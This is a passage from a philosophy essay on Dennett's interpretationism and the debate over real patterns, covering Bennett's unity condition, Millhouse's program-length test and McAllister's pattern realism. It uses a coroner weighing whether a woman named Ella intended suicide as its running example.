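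In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett separated whether statements like "she wants to die" are really true from whether there are such things as desires. The statement could be true even if the noun "desire" misleads us into looking for an object. So the coroner need not find an intention in Ella's brain before recording that she intended to kill herself. Bennett also agreed with Dennett that if nothing settles whether a creature believes one thing or another, we should not suppose that one answer is right and we just can't find out which.

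He wanted stricter rules than Dennett's about when we may attribute beliefs and desires at all. His "unity condition" allows it only when doing so groups together episodes of behavior that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, and this usually brings it food. The chemical explains all the waving, so we don't need to credit the animal with wanting food. If it also digs, climbs and swims for food, in response to different smells and sounds, the desire for food connects these activities.

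The same condition can help us choose between two attributions. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives a warning cry wants its companions to climb a tree or to believe that there is a leopard nearby. We would have evidence for the second if it also cried out when climbing would not help them but knowing about the leopard would. Similarly, if Ella gave away her cat, let her lease run out and stopped taking medicine that she needed, a wish to die would connect all three acts, while a wish to move abroad would connect only the first two.

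Bennett's condition therefore gives the coroner something to look for beyond a score. Brown needs more than the death to support his claim, and Jones needs more than a general impression that Ella liked her life. But both could have groups of acts to cite, and Bennett expected the condition to show why attributions are often indeterminate. In his example, an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark of the same size. If it ignores bark on all other occasions, we can conclude that it wants flies and sometimes makes mistakes. If it never meets flies or bark in any other way, we may be unable to decide what it wants, and Bennett thought this did not matter much. In Ella's case the answer matters a great deal, but its importance gives us no more evidence.

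### Stricter and looser tests

In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) proposes a test meant to make Dennett's view more realist without losing its flexibility. The test is how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a pattern. Millhouse argues that if the pattern is well established in the system, a short computer program can work out the interpretation.

The length of the program matters because a long enough program could interpret even a stone as playing chess. A stone warming in the sun passes through many slightly different states. The program could use a list to pair the first state with the opening position of a famous game, the second with the position after one move, and so on to checkmate. But the list would have to contain the whole game, so the chess would come from the list rather than the stone. A program that reads the positions off a real chessboard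 needs only a few rules about squares and pieces, however long the game lasts.

For Ella, such a program would take a description of her physical state and list her attitudes. Brown's and Jones's interpretations might well need programs of different lengths. Suppose that when she pulled the trigger, she was in much the same kind of state as when she did other things that both men call intentional. Jones's program would then need an extra clause that Brown's didn't, to exclude this one act. Engel had asked Dennett for systematic connections between attitudes and physical facts, and a short program would provide them.

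But Millhouse's test does not guarantee that only one interpretation will pass. Two short programs can disagree, as do the account on which the diner loves steak and the one on which the diner hates it, and which program is shorter may depend on the language we write them in. The test is good at ruling out interpretations that depend on long lists, but Brown's and Jones's interpretations need not depend on such lists.

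McAllister, by contrast, argues that every pattern in a set of data is real. There are infinitely many ways to divide data into pattern and noise, and he finds no objective feature that separates the real patterns from the rest. He thinks successful prediction doesn't separate them either. If a pattern fits new data less well than old, we have learned only that its noise level is higher than we supposed, and any cut-off for acceptable noise would be our own choice.

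He also rejects Dennett's appeal to short descriptions. Suppose one pattern has a real cause and another fits the data by coincidence. The first may give the shorter description now, but if other influences on the data change, the second may give the shorter one, even though the first pattern's cause still affects the data. This is a good objection to judging Ella's desires by description length alone. If she wanted to live but fell ill and had to do whatever her doctor told her, an interpreter who was right about this desire would predict her behavior less well than before, but would still be right about what she wanted.

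James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to reduce the number of patterns that count as real. According to McAllister, their definition allows at most one in any set of data, and they give no reason to think that the world produces only one. If he is right about the definition, it would exclude whichever of Brown's and Jones's schemes was even slightly less economical. Ross's earlier definition, as Champagne sets it out, is less strict. It requires a pattern to support predictions, to give a shorter description than a full record, and to keep track of something that we would otherwise miss. Both schemes might meet these conditions, since each was right about 50 choices that the other got wrong, although a detailed enough theory of Ella's brain might keep track of those choices too.

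McAllister's conclusion that all patterns are real doesn't help Brown or Jones. It makes their patterns real, but it also makes real any arbitrary series of numbers that we subtract from the data. Calling Brown's pattern real would then give the coroner no reason to prefer it to an astrologer's. McAllister argues that since the world causes all the data, something in the world must cause each part we pick out. That seems to be a mistake. If Ella's mother gives her five coins, we can write five as nine minus four, but nobody gave her nine coins or took four away.

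His best examples come from science, where several patterns in the same data do have separate causes. The surface of the sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies from place to place. It is also about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and oceanographers attribute differences on this scale to tides, currents, winds and the density of the water. These descriptions can all be true because the effects add up to the height we measure. Ella's wish to see her sister and her despair about her debts could similarly each explain some of what she did, but she could not both intend and not intend to kill herself.
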